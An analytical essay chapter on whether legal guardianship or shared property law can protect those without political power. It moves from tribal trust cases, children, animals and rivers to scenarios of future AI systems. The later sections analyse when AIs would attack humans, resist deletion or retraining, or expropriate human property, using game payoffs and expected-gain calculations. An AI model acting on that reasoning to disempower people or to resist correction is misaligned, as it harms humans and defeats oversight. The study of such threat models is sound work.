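A smaller case may better show how little votes matter once a right is in the constitution. The Nuchatlaht, who live off the west coast of Vancouver Island, had fewer than 200 members when they sued in 2017. In April 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal recognized their title to the whole area they claimed on Nootka Island. The judges wrote that such claims succeed on legal principles and not "by virtue of a political imperative" (quoted in Mondaq's *BC Court Of Appeal Confirms Aboriginal Title To Entire Claim Area*). The province appealed even though the Nuchatlaht had left private land out of their claim, and Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the appeal.

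## Guardianship: protection for those who cannot act for themselves

The Nuchatlaht had few votes, but they could hire lawyers, choose what land to claim, and appeal when a trial judge ruled against them. A baby or an elephant can do none of these things. The law usually provides for those who cannot act for themselves through guardianship, in which one party holds and exercises legal powers on behalf of another, the ward.

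A guardian has a legal duty to look after a ward but does not take the ward's orders, and the ward usually cannot replace him. Guardians, like trustees, are fiduciaries, meaning that they must put the interests of the person they serve ahead of their own. A ward's position differs from that of a citizen, who can press her own claims, and from that of a client, who can instruct her lawyer and dismiss him. A guardian also differs from an ally, who helps by choice and can stop at any time.

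If guardianship works, it seriously weakens the membership claim, because a polity could then protect people without votes, money or friends by making someone responsible for protecting them. The federal government's guardianship of Indian tribes is one of the longest tests of whether guardianship works.

### A duty that came with a power

In 1831 John Marshall had only compared the tribes to wards, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Kagama* (1886) turned the comparison into a source of federal power. Kagama and another Indian faced a federal trial for killing a third on the Hoopa Valley reservation in California, under a law Congress had passed the year before. Justice Samuel Miller could not find authority for the law in the Constitution's text, and thought it "a very strained construction" to treat a murder statute as a regulation of commerce. He based the authority on the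 tribes' weakness, which he admitted was largely the government's own doing. From that weakness, he wrote, "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power." He added that the tribes' neighbors were often their "deadliest enemies", which is a fair reason to prefer a more distant government as guardian.

The power took effect at once, but the duty was much harder to enforce in court. The strongest statement of the duty comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seminole Nation v. United States* (1942). An 1856 treaty required the government to pay $25,000 a year in interest to the members of the tribe individually. In the early 1870s, at the tribal council's request, it instead paid about $66,000 of this money to the tribe's treasurer and creditors. The tribe later argued that the council had been corrupt and that federal officials had known it. Justice Frank Murphy wrote that the government's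 conduct had to meet "the most exacting fiduciary standards". If officials had known that the council was cheating its people, the government would have to pay again, except for any money the council had spent for the tribe's benefit. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to determine what the officials had known and how the money had been spent.

The Seminole were in a weaker position than Murphy's language suggests. They had already won $1.3 million in the lower court, but lost it because Congress had not given that court jurisdiction over most of their claims. They needed a new statute before they could try again. The second time, the lower court found that the government owed them $18,388.30. It also found that the government could set against this $705,337.33 for things it had bought the tribe without being obliged to, although a private guardian could hardly deduct decades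 of gifts to his ward from a debt he owed the ward.

### The missing accounts

After allotment, the government kept many plots in trust. The Interior Department leased them for grazing, logging and drilling, and was supposed to pass the income to the owners through individual accounts. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, and several others sued because the department could not tell them what their accounts should contain. According to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, they at first asked only for an accounting and their legal costs.

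The trial judge, Royce Lamberth, held two cabinet secretaries in contempt in 1999 for failing to produce records. That December he ruled that the government had breached its duties as trustee. He then kept control of the case for five years to supervise reforms and ordered regular progress reports, according to the Native news outlet ICT. The appeals court upheld his finding of a breach in 2001, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Cobell v. Norton* (2001).

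The government then resisted for years. In 2003 Congress suspended the accounting duty for about a year. In 2006 the appeals court took Lamberth off the case at the government's request, because he had called the department a relic of a racist and imperialist government. His successor, James Robertson, decided in 2008 that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend, and awarded the account holders $455.6 million, though they had claimed $47 billion. The appeals court reversed him the next year. It held that the account holders still had a right to an accounting and that the judge could approve an efficient way of doing one, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cobell v. Salazar* (2009) explains.

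Nobody ever completed it. In December 2009 the government agreed to settle for $3.4 billion, and the Department of the Interior expected as many as half a million people to receive payments. The settlement became final in November 2012. It provided $1.5 billion for the account holders and $1.9 billion to buy small shares in divided plots from willing owners, according to Agri-Pulse's *Interior Secretary Salazar announces final steps on Cobell settlement* (2012).

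Although judges held a guardian to account in *Cobell*, the case is poor evidence that guardianship protects people who cannot act for themselves. The account holders won because they found lawyers and money, including part of a fellowship that Cobell had received. They also had a clear 1994 statute in which Congress told the department to account for the funds.

### The Navajo Nation's water

The Navajo Nation had no such statute when it asked for an accounting of its water. An 1868 treaty made the reservation the tribe's "permanent home", and under the *Winters* decision of 1908 the land came with a right to the water it needed. The government holds at least some of these rights in trust, but nobody has determined how much water they cover. Members of the tribe use about seven gallons a day for all their household needs, less than a tenth of what an average American household uses.

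Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023) described how the Navajo had tried to get an answer about their water rights. In the 1950s the federal government joined a lawsuit between Arizona and California over the Colorado River, partly to protect the rights of the Navajo and 24 other tribes. In 1956 the Navajo and six other tribes complained to the Court that their representative had a conflict of interest, but the Court refused to accept their motion. In 1961 the Navajo asked to join the case themselves. The government opposed this because it was already representing tribes, although it conceded that it had submitted no evidence of Navajo claims to the river's main stream. The Court refused again, and its 1964 decree allotted water to five other tribes but none to the Navajo.

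The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2023 that the government did not have to assess the Navajo Nation's water needs or make a plan to meet them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the United States is "a sovereign, not a private trustee", and owes tribes only the duties it has expressly accepted in a treaty, statute or regulation. The 1868 treaty obliged it to build schools and to supply seeds for up to three years, so the two sides evidently knew how to specify a duty when they wanted one. Kavanaugh also thought that elected officials should divide scarce water, and noted that Congress had authorized billions of dollars for Navajo water projects.

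A court order to secure water could have become very expensive, but Gorsuch replied that the tribe was not asking for pipelines. It wanted its trustee to find out what it held in trust and, if it had been giving away Navajo water, to plan how to stop. His reading of the request seems fairer to me than Kavanaugh's. A private trustee who refused to say what was in the trust would soon be removed.

 The complaint did go somewhat further than he allowed, since it also sought a plan to meet the tribe's needs.

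The government is a flawed guardian of the tribes because it also serves people whose interests conflict with theirs, and because it largely decides for itself what it owes them. The Interior Department holds tribal water in trust while running dams that supply farms and cities. In *Nevada v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court held the Pyramid Lake Paiute to a 1944 water decree, although the government had represented both the tribe and an irrigation project competing for water from the same river. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the government could not follow the "fastidious standards of a private fiduciary" when Congress had given it other interests to represent.

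The Bureau of Indian Affairs still describes the trust responsibility as "a legally enforceable fiduciary obligation" to protect tribal lands and resources. E&E News' *Supreme Court water ruling deals blow to Navajo Nation* reports that the Interior Department promised to uphold its trust obligations just after arguing against the Navajo Nation in court. The government has protected tribes better when the threat came from someone else, as when it sued Montana settlers in *Winters*. The Navajo now depend on Congress again, because a proposed settlement of their Colorado River claims in Arizona is waiting for its approval (Clark, *Gorsuch's Dissent*, 2026).

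### Children

Parents have more power over their children than the Interior Department ever had over a tribe, yet most children do fairly well, mainly because their parents usually love them. It also helps that most children will one day vote and that every legislator and judge was once a child, whereas few federal officials have ever belonged to a tribe.

The state has often been a careless guardian of children. In 1964 an Arizona judge sent Gerald Gault, who was fifteen, to a state industrial school for up to six years over a lewd telephone call. An adult would have faced a small fine or at most two months in jail. Gault had no lawyer, and the woman who complained about him never testified. Arizona argued that he did not need a defendant's protections because the state was acting as a kindly parent. In *In re Gault* (1967) the Supreme Court disagreed and gave children in such cases the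 right to a lawyer and to question witnesses, which let them contest the state's case against them.

Courts are less willing to make the state step in. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that a father was beating his small son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Constitution did not require the county to protect Joshua from his father. As in the Navajo case, the majority was reluctant to find a duty to act that no lawmaker had written down.

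Canada's residential schools help separate the effects of sympathy from those of future votes. For about a century the government paid churches to run boarding schools that took some 150,000 Indigenous children away from their families and languages. Thousands died, and abuse was widespread. The officials in charge had once been children themselves, but not Indigenous children, and this seems to have made a great difference. Former pupils eventually sued and received more than C$4 billion under a 2006 settlement, though this came too late for many of them. Wards who grow up can therefore hold a guardian to account, even if only long after the harm.

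### An elephant, a monkey and a river

Unlike children, animals never grow up to vote, and no judge has ever been in their position. Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977 and spent years apart from other elephants. In 2018 an advocacy group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, sought habeas corpus for her and asked a court to move her to a sanctuary. Habeas corpus was the same procedure that freed Standing Bear. In 2022 New York's highest court refused by five to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects human beings, and that animals cannot take on the legal duties that go with rights. She also worried about what a ruling for Happy would mean for farms, laboratories and pet owners. Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that babies have no duties either, and that judges had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

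DiFiore's worry about farms suggests that the burden of protecting animals in general mattered as well as the meaning of "person". Even if Happy had won, a group that had appointed itself to speak for her would have decided her future. The case of Naruto, a macaque, illustrates the risk. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued a photographer for infringing Naruto's copyright in pictures he had taken of himself. After a hearing that went badly, PETA settled with the photographer and tried to end the appeal. In 2018 the appeals court complained that PETA seemed to be using Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals."

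Animals have gained more from voters than from lawsuits in their own names. In 2018 nearly 63 percent of California's voters chose to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures, although they could expect to pay more for food. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. The law gives real protection to animals, which have no place in the polity, but it was passed by human allies who kept the right to eat them.

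New Zealand's Whanganui River has a better-designed guardianship than Happy the elephant was likely to get. In 2017 Parliament passed an act making the river a legal person, as part of a settlement with Māori who had pursued their claims to it since the nineteenth century. The Crown nominates one of the river's two representatives and the tribes with interests in the river nominate the other, but both must act for the river rather than for whoever nominated them. Parliament also provided a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health. A river has no wishes to misread, and the tribes can object if its representatives neglect it. However, the act preserved existing rights, so a power company could keep diverting water from the headwaters.

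A court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand tried something similar that March, when it declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The officials did not want the role, and the state appealed, partly because it feared that flood victims would sue them for damages. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

### Could a dog be a citizen?

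The philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think that guardianship offers some animals too little. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they propose treating wild animals as sovereign communities and giving animals such as city pigeons, which live among people without being tame, a right to stay but not full membership. They argue that domesticated animals should be citizens:

1. Humans brought these animals into their society and bred them to depend on it, so most could no longer live anywhere else.
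2. A society that brings in others permanently must accept them as full members, and may not keep them as a lower caste.
3. Full members are citizens, who are entitled not only to care but also to a say in how the society treats them.
4. People can have such a say without being able to reason about laws. Someone with a severe cognitive disability can show what she wants to people who know her well, and they can help her act on it. This is assisted agency.
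5. Domesticated animals can also show what they want, form trusting relationships, and learn to follow shared rules.

Domesticated animals should be citizens, with humans who help them exercise their citizenship. Unlike a guardian, who may decide what is good for the ward, these assistants have to find out what the animal itself prefers.

People interpreting an animal's preferences may find whichever ones suit themselves. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that the same danger exists with disabled people, and that the answer is to get to know the individual better and offer real choices. Some evidence suggests this can work. In 1965 a British government committee recommended against fine wire floors for caged hens, presumably because they looked uncomfortable. When the researchers Hughes and Black let hens choose in 1973, the hens preferred the fine wire. But the test could show only which floor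 they preferred, because life without cages was not among the choices.

The law professor Gary Francione rejects the second premise. He thinks domestication itself is wrong, and that humans should care for the domesticated animals now alive but stop breeding more. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that an unjust beginning does not make a group's continued existence unjust, and they give the descendants of slaves as an example. They also deny that depending on others is undignified, since everyone does so for part of life. Their reply is persuasive for dogs, but less so for chickens bred to grow so fast that their legs fail.

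A critic can also accept most of the duties but reject the word "citizen", arguing that citizens must be able to take part in making common rules. Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that this would exclude some humans too. The critic could reply that those humans are members for whom others act, and that calling this citizenship adds nothing. The dispute matters less for the membership claim than it may seem. *Zoopolis* is about what humans owe to animals, and a cow with citizenship still could not punish an official who ignored her, so her citizenship would protect her only as far as her assistants could influence other humans.

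### When guardianship works

Guardianship seems to work best when someone other than the guardian checks what he does. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 20 cases in which guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people, many of them elderly. In most of these cases the courts had not adequately supervised the guardian after appointing him. The person checking also needs some independence. Judge Royce Lamberth made more progress with the Interior Department than its own officials had, but he could not stop Congress from suspending the accounting of Indian trust funds.

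Wards are also better protected when someone can remove the guardian. No court can dismiss the United States as trustee, but since 1975 tribes have been able to take over many of the programs that federal officials ran for them. *Bureaucrats and Indians* (1994), a study of reservation forests by the economists Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves, found that productivity and timber prices rose as tribal workers replaced federal ones. The tribal workers may have been no more skilled, and the gains may have come from their answering to the people who owned the trees.

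Neither check is much use unless somebody complains. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years under a guardianship that gave her father control of her money, while she continued to perform and earn millions. For most of that time she could not choose her own lawyer. In June 2021 she told the judge in open court that she wanted the guardianship to end. The judge let her hire a lawyer the next month, suspended her father in September and ended the arrangement in November. Few wards are as famous as Spears, and many cannot speak at all. Someone else has to complain for them, such as a relative, an inspector or, on the Whanganui, a tribe that has cared about the river for centuries. Guardianship therefore tends to work best for the wards who need it least, because a ward who can complain, hire a lawyer and get a guardian replaced already has much of what membership offers.

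## Human property and safety under a law shared with AIs

Humans might avoid depending on others to act for them, as a ward does, if AI systems needed a law of property and contract for their dealings with one another and the same law covered humans. This would not require AIs to care about humans, or humans to have votes or friends among the AIs. In much the same way, a rule that American businesses needed for themselves protected the Russian company with the shipbuilding contracts.

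Under a law shared with AIs, humans in an AI-dominated order would be legal persons who owned property, a weaker form of membership than being citizens or voters. They could not punish an official who failed to protect them. But AIs might punish the official for fear that their own property would be next. The argument for the membership claim omits this possibility.

### Retirees in a foreign country

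The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of this idea in 2009. When he asked his students what sort of future robots they wanted, most chose weak ones of low status. Experts at a workshop he had just attended accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. A person who had to move abroad, he argued, would want a place where she could sell her skills, buy good things cheaply and not fear for her life or property. She would not look for a country of short, sickly people, or choose one by its answers to a survey of values. If she were retiring, her skills would matter less, and she would depend on her savings and the law that protected them.

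Hanson thinks that once robots become far more capable than people, humans will be like retirees. They will have little work to sell, but they can own property, and in a very rich economy even a small income might buy a comfortable life. This works only if robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves.

Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* argues that robots who share a legal system with humans would have reasons not to kill or rob them. Short people could perhaps kill all the tall people tonight if they acted together, but they don't, partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Everyone of working age could likewise rob the retired. But such a robbery is hard to organize, so it would be worthwhile only if the victims owned enough, and one success would make the next easier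 to organize. A group with friends and business partners everywhere would also hear of the plan early, and could retaliate or propose a different victim. Hanson therefore wanted robots to live, work and trade with humans under ordinary institutions, since violence is more common between groups that live apart.

Today's retirees are an imperfect comparison because they vote, have younger relatives who love them, and belong to a group most workers expect to join. A foreigner who retires abroad has fewer of these protections but usually still keeps her house.

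Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, asked whether law would survive among agents without compassion. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority before somebody informs on him, and his recruits have to consider that one successful robbery would make another easier to arrange, perhaps with them as the victims. Neither obstacle depends on anyone being kind. A few very powerful agents could conspire more easily than millions could, but a large population of powerful agents would face much the same obstacles as people do now, however weak everyone else was.

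Grace also identified what may be the argument's main weakness. When two groups are obviously distinct, everyone can predict which side the others will take. Robbing only one group may then look like a special case, so the robbers need not fear being robbed themselves. She thought humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures than beside a single, clearly separate kind, and that giving humans and robots different laws would be a terrible mistake.

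### The prisoner's dilemma under present law

Hanson and Grace imagine a law that already covers both humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what would happen without one. They treat the two as players in a game, in which the AIs are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and have some goals that their makers did not intend.

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it, and the police would take the owner's side if the AI resisted. An AI that expects this has a reason to disable humans first, and humans who expect that have a reason to act sooner. Each side can leave the other alone or attack by trying to disempower it permanently.

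| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding off. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding off. Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

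An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted, but whether this works depends on how much there is to divide. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans respect this right but still make the AIs work for them, with payoffs of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans. The AIs would obey, since fighting brings them only 1,000, and humans would prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999 in total, instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Any protection humans gave would also reduce their own payoff, so the AIs would doubt that it would last. This is the first premise of the membership claim with the roles reversed, since the AIs are the weaker party here.

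Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine for people who own computers, in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without a court to enforce the bargain, either side could take what it wanted and give nothing in return, so neither would trade. If a court can enforce it, each side gains 3 from an honest exchange. That is tiny next to 5,000, but they can trade again, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001. A single contract not to fight would be useless, because if one side attacked, no court would be left to enforce it.

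AIs would need two further rights to make contracts worth having. Property rights would let them keep what they earned. The right to sue for wrongful harm, under tort law, would stop people from forcing AIs into bargains by threatening to destroy them. Corporations already have all these rights without being expected to share the goals of the people they deal with.

The model proves less than Salib and Goldstein suggest. Even in the game with contracts, a player who tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing, so attacking is still the best response to an attack. War remains a stable outcome alongside peace, and peace requires each side to believe that the other will choose it. Salib and Goldstein also say that players who care less about later gains than earlier ones will just need more exchanges, but this is true only if the players are extremely patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction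 *d* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 percent. An AI that saw one chance in a thousand of trade ending after each exchange would do better by attacking a peaceful partner. Patience therefore matters more than Salib and Goldstein allow, although the figures are arbitrary and larger gains from trade would leave more room for impatience.

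Salib and Goldstein accept a bigger limitation, which is that humans need something to sell. AIs might buy land and machines from humans, but only until they had all they wanted. After that, human work would have to be worth paying for. Salib and Goldstein think it might be, even if AIs did every job better. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to spend a full hour on them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in earnings. An AI with very valuable things to do might hire people to look after its servers for the same reason.

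Whether an AI would hire humans depends on which resource it is short of. People do not need computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could save chips by hiring humans. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would let humans "starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it, and do the work itself with less energy.

### Owners who produce nothing

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In *The case for AI property rights*, he imagines a world in which AIs do all the work and humans live on income from land and companies. AIs with lasting goals would have the right to refuse work, earn wages and own property, and humans could no longer own them.

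Assadi's main example is Alaska. The state's property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't do this, but the larger reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing.

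He supports this with the example of Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned crops. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia is a poor guide to the Alaska case, because it was fighting a civil war and the Bolsheviks were taking property from nearly everyone. In Alaska, one group would lose its property while the law went on protecting all the others.

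An Alaskan is also very like any other American, while a human who produces nothing is not much like an AI. Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for his podcast, asked why working AIs should worry about their own property when useless humans lost theirs. Assadi's answer runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be many kinds of AI, and newer kinds will keep making older ones obsolete.
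2. An older AI will therefore reach a point where it owns property but has no work that anyone wants.
3. It will then be in the position that humans are in already.
4. If AIs have robbed humans for being useless, it can expect the same treatment.

AIs that expect to become obsolete have a reason to protect humans. Filan then imagined a group of AIs so good that nothing could ever replace them. Assadi replied that these AIs would still employ or trade with weaker AIs, which might go on strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed.

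People's fear of becoming useless has influenced at least one government. In 1940 and 1941 the Nazi regime gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the bishop of Münster, warned from the pulpit that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would badly wounded soldiers. Hitler halted the gassings three weeks later, and public unrest was probably one reason. But many objectors were relatives of the victims, and doctors went on killing patients more quietly, by starvation and drugs, until the end of the war.

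Filan also asked why anyone would pay to train an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi thinks companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings willingly, or the law could give the company a share. Filan objected that a company that could train AIs to hand over their earnings could presumably train them to do whatever it wanted, so property rights would hardly be needed for safety. Assadi agreed that there would be much less reason for property rights if this control lasted. He expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to control, but thinks the values of later ones will drift, and wants property law to be in place by then.

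### When robbing humans would pay

An illustrative calculation helps locate the disagreement. Suppose a coalition of AIs can take everything humans own, worth *G*, but there is a chance *p* that the property system then fails and the coalition loses *L*. The coalition can expect to gain from taking the property when *G* is greater than *p* times *L*.

Suppose the world's wealth is 100 and the coalition includes every AI. Suppose also that if the robbery failed, the AIs would lose everything they had owned before it, which is about the most favorable assumption for Assadi.

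| | Humans own 1 percent | Humans own 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from taking (*G*) | 1 | 50 |
| Loss if the system fails (*L*) | 99 | 50 |
| Taking pays if the chance of failure is below | about 1 percent | 100 percent |

If humans own 1 percent of the property, a 2 percent chance that the system will fail is enough to deter the AIs from taking it. The AIs gain by taking the humans' share when it is half, unless the system is certain to fail. If a failure would cost the AIs only half of what they owned, the minimum chance needed to deter them in the first case rises to about 2 percent, and in the second case they gain even if failure is certain.

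So humans would be safer with a small share of property, though that share might still be worth a lot. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal today's entire economy. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, by earning and investing. But humans start out owning nearly everything, so the danger would come if AIs grew strong enough to take human property while humans still had a large part of it.

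The calculation leaves out the cost of the robbery. As Hanson suggested, the AIs would have no reason to take 1 if organizing the robbery and overcoming resistance cost them 2. But robbing a small group might alarm fewer AIs, so *p* may be lower when humans own little.

A smaller coalition of AIs would also have less to lose by robbing humans. A group that owned only 10 percent of all wealth would still stand to gain 1 but could lose only 10, so it would be tempted whenever the chance of failure was below 10 percent. Most of the damage would fall on other AIs, which gives them a reason to stop it, but they would have to be vigilant. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying some expropriation. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 39 percent, and a first success would make others more likely to follow. Assadi found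 this somewhat concerning and hoped that AIs would police one another.

Assadi and his critics disagree mostly about *p*. If AIs can rob humans without alarming one another, *p* is close to zero, and even a 1 percent share is not safe.

### Drawing the line at humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, believe that *p* would indeed be very small. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they point out that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. Likewise, an AI could respect other AIs' property and ignore humans' property without inconsistency. AIs might not even need to judge one another by their conduct, because they may be able to inspect one another's minds or jointly build a new AI that they all trust. Humans could not take part in such arrangements,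 because they could not tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them.

Assadi replies that people don't trade with hens because a hen cannot understand an offer. He borrows an example from Grace, who pointed out that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if people could explain the job to them. Humans can understand offers, and they need not understand everything the stronger party does. For example, a man who sells ice cream on a beach may not know how Amazon is organized, but Amazon does not seize his stock.

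This is a better answer to the point about communication than to the point about power. The ice cream seller is safe partly because he and Amazon live under a state that is stronger than either. If AIs were dominant, they would also have most of the power behind the state, and humans might lose their leverage over governments.

Filan tested Assadi's argument about the fear of being next by applying it to pigs. If people thought as Assadi expects AIs to think, they would spare pigs to avoid setting an example for future AIs. Assadi answered that this had never occurred to most people, whereas AIs will know from the start that other AIs are coming. He added that animals do not follow any such rule themselves. Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk have had every chance to think about it. He was fairly sure that they are more often vegetarian than the public but that most still eat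 meat. This evidence is informal, and one person's diet has almost no effect on what AIs will do, while a mass robbery of humans would be a very public precedent. Still, the fear's small influence on the people best placed to feel it counts against Assadi's argument.

Human societies provide better evidence than farms do, and most of it also favors Yudkowsky and Soares. In the American South, slaveholders took the labor of enslaved people and sold their children, while property among free white people stayed secure. In *Dred Scott*, Chief Justice Roger Taney used the Fifth Amendment's protection of property to strike down a federal ban on slavery in the western territories. The tribes lost most of their land through allotment, while white farmers still trusted their own deeds. In both cases, the calculation's *p* was close to zero.

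The best reply is that no white American expected to become Black or Indian, but an AI may well expect to become obsolete. If AIs think of the victims as "owners who no longer produce anything", nearly every AI is in danger of the same treatment, but if they think of them as "humans", no AI is. Both descriptions would be accurate, and the AIs that wanted the property would have a strong reason to encourage others to think of the victims as humans.

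Hanson and Grace hoped that mixing humans and AIs would make the line between them harder to draw. Assadi adds that denying AIs rights would make it sharper, because enslaved people who revolted have often killed free people indiscriminately, as in Haiti in 1804. But a dominant group that profits from such a line can use the law to keep it clear. In Virginia, many children had an enslaved mother and a free white father, and a 1662 statute settled that they were slaves.

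Yudkowsky and Soares also ask readers to imagine a city where the law lets mice make all the important decisions and own most of the property, and humans must obey them. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but they would surely end up with almost all the power. An arrangement that gives the weak legal authority over the strong is unstable.

Unlike the mice, Assadi's humans would not be in command and would eventually own only a small part of the wealth, so their position is somewhat better. The city of mice is closer to the 50 percent column of the table than to the 1 percent column. People also respect the property of some owners who could never defend it. A baby can inherit a house, and strangers do not move in. But the adults who enforce the baby's rights were once babies, and many have children. No AI was ever a human, so the example helps Assadi only if AIs expect to become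 idle one day as the humans did.

All these replies depend on there being many AIs. A single AI that could do everything for itself would have no partners to frighten and no use for property law. *If Anyone Builds It* treats this as a serious possibility, and Assadi accepts that property rights would not help humans in that case. He considers it unlikely, and at the beginning of 2026 he put the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without additional chips, at 5 to 10 percent.

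Assadi's estimate starts from the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If that number is above one, progress feeds on itself and accelerates. He gave roughly even odds that it had recently been above one, but past researchers also had a growing supply of chips and data. In an explosion, the chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to produce their own data, so he lowered the odds substantially. He admits that the measurements are very noisy, and the final figure is a personal judgment.

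AIs could also act as one without an intelligence explosion. Salib and Goldstein accept that millions of copies of one system, with the same goals and good communication, might act as a single player. Assadi thinks separate AIs will find it harder to unite than his critics suppose. Even rational parties fail to reach agreement when they can't safely reveal what they know or commit to future actions. Neural networks are hard to read, even for other AIs, and one party could hide a back door in an AI that several had built to enforce a treaty. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs would cooperate perfectly, but they might not need perfect cooperation to take human property, since the United States took most of a continent despite its internal quarrels.

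Assadi does not claim that property rights would make humans safe. He told Filan that the risk of something like extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10 percent if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

### The Cherokee and the Tasmanians

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often stronger societies have taken everything from weaker ones. He points out that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles after the conquest of Mexico, and that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them that taxing the Chinese would be more profitable. He argues that when conquerors did take nearly everything because it was profitable, the two peoples usually shared no legal system and there was a very large gap between them. Humans and AIs can avoid that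 outcome if AIs join the human property system early.

He regards Tasmania as the clearest case of total expropriation that made sense for the people who did it. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its tools and techniques. On his account, the British could not have negotiated because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered fighting, and the British moved the surviving Tasmanians to another island, where most of them died.

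The government was partly responsible for the lack of a shared law. The Tasmanians were subjects under British law, but in 1828 the governor declared martial law against them. The two sides could bargain, but the British seem to have had little reason to keep their promises. In 1846 a group of Tasmanians exiled on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it.

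The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had done much of what he recommends. Thomas Jefferson's policy, as Assadi describes it, was to persuade Indians to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, and then to acquire the rest. The Cherokee took up farming, and they also had courts, a constitution and treaties with the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in their favor in *Worcester v. Georgia*, but they still lost their land. As Justice William Johnson implied in an 1831 opinion, settling down as farmers had made them a greater obstacle to people who wanted it.

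Assadi answers that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. He blames Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out, and thinks that breaking faith with the Cherokee made other tribes less willing to negotiate and the later wars worse. There is some truth in this. The Seminole fought removal from Florida for seven years, at great expense to the United States. But the government went on making treaties with tribes for another thirty years, often because the tribes had little choice, so its broken promises hurt it less than the theory requires. The losses also fell mainly on the country as a whole while Georgians got the land, just as the small coalition in the calculation keeps the gain and shares the loss.

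In that situation the larger group is supposed to step in. Filan remarked that the United States could hardly have policed Jackson, who was its president. Assadi agreed and blamed a bad political system or bad preferences among the voters. This is a large concession, because his explanation makes the safety of the weak depend on what the strong want, and Hanson had hoped that a shared law would make the values of the strong much less important.

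Filan then asked about partial expropriation. Assadi estimates that Jefferson's plan would have left the Indians perhaps a tenth of their land, after what Assadi called a semi-coerced sale. He thinks the plan was economically rational but does not claim it was just. If AIs treated humans as Jefferson meant to treat the Cherokee, humans would survive but lose most of what they had. Assadi expects wars and some expropriation to continue in a world of AIs, but thinks most of it would be less likely if AIs had their own property.

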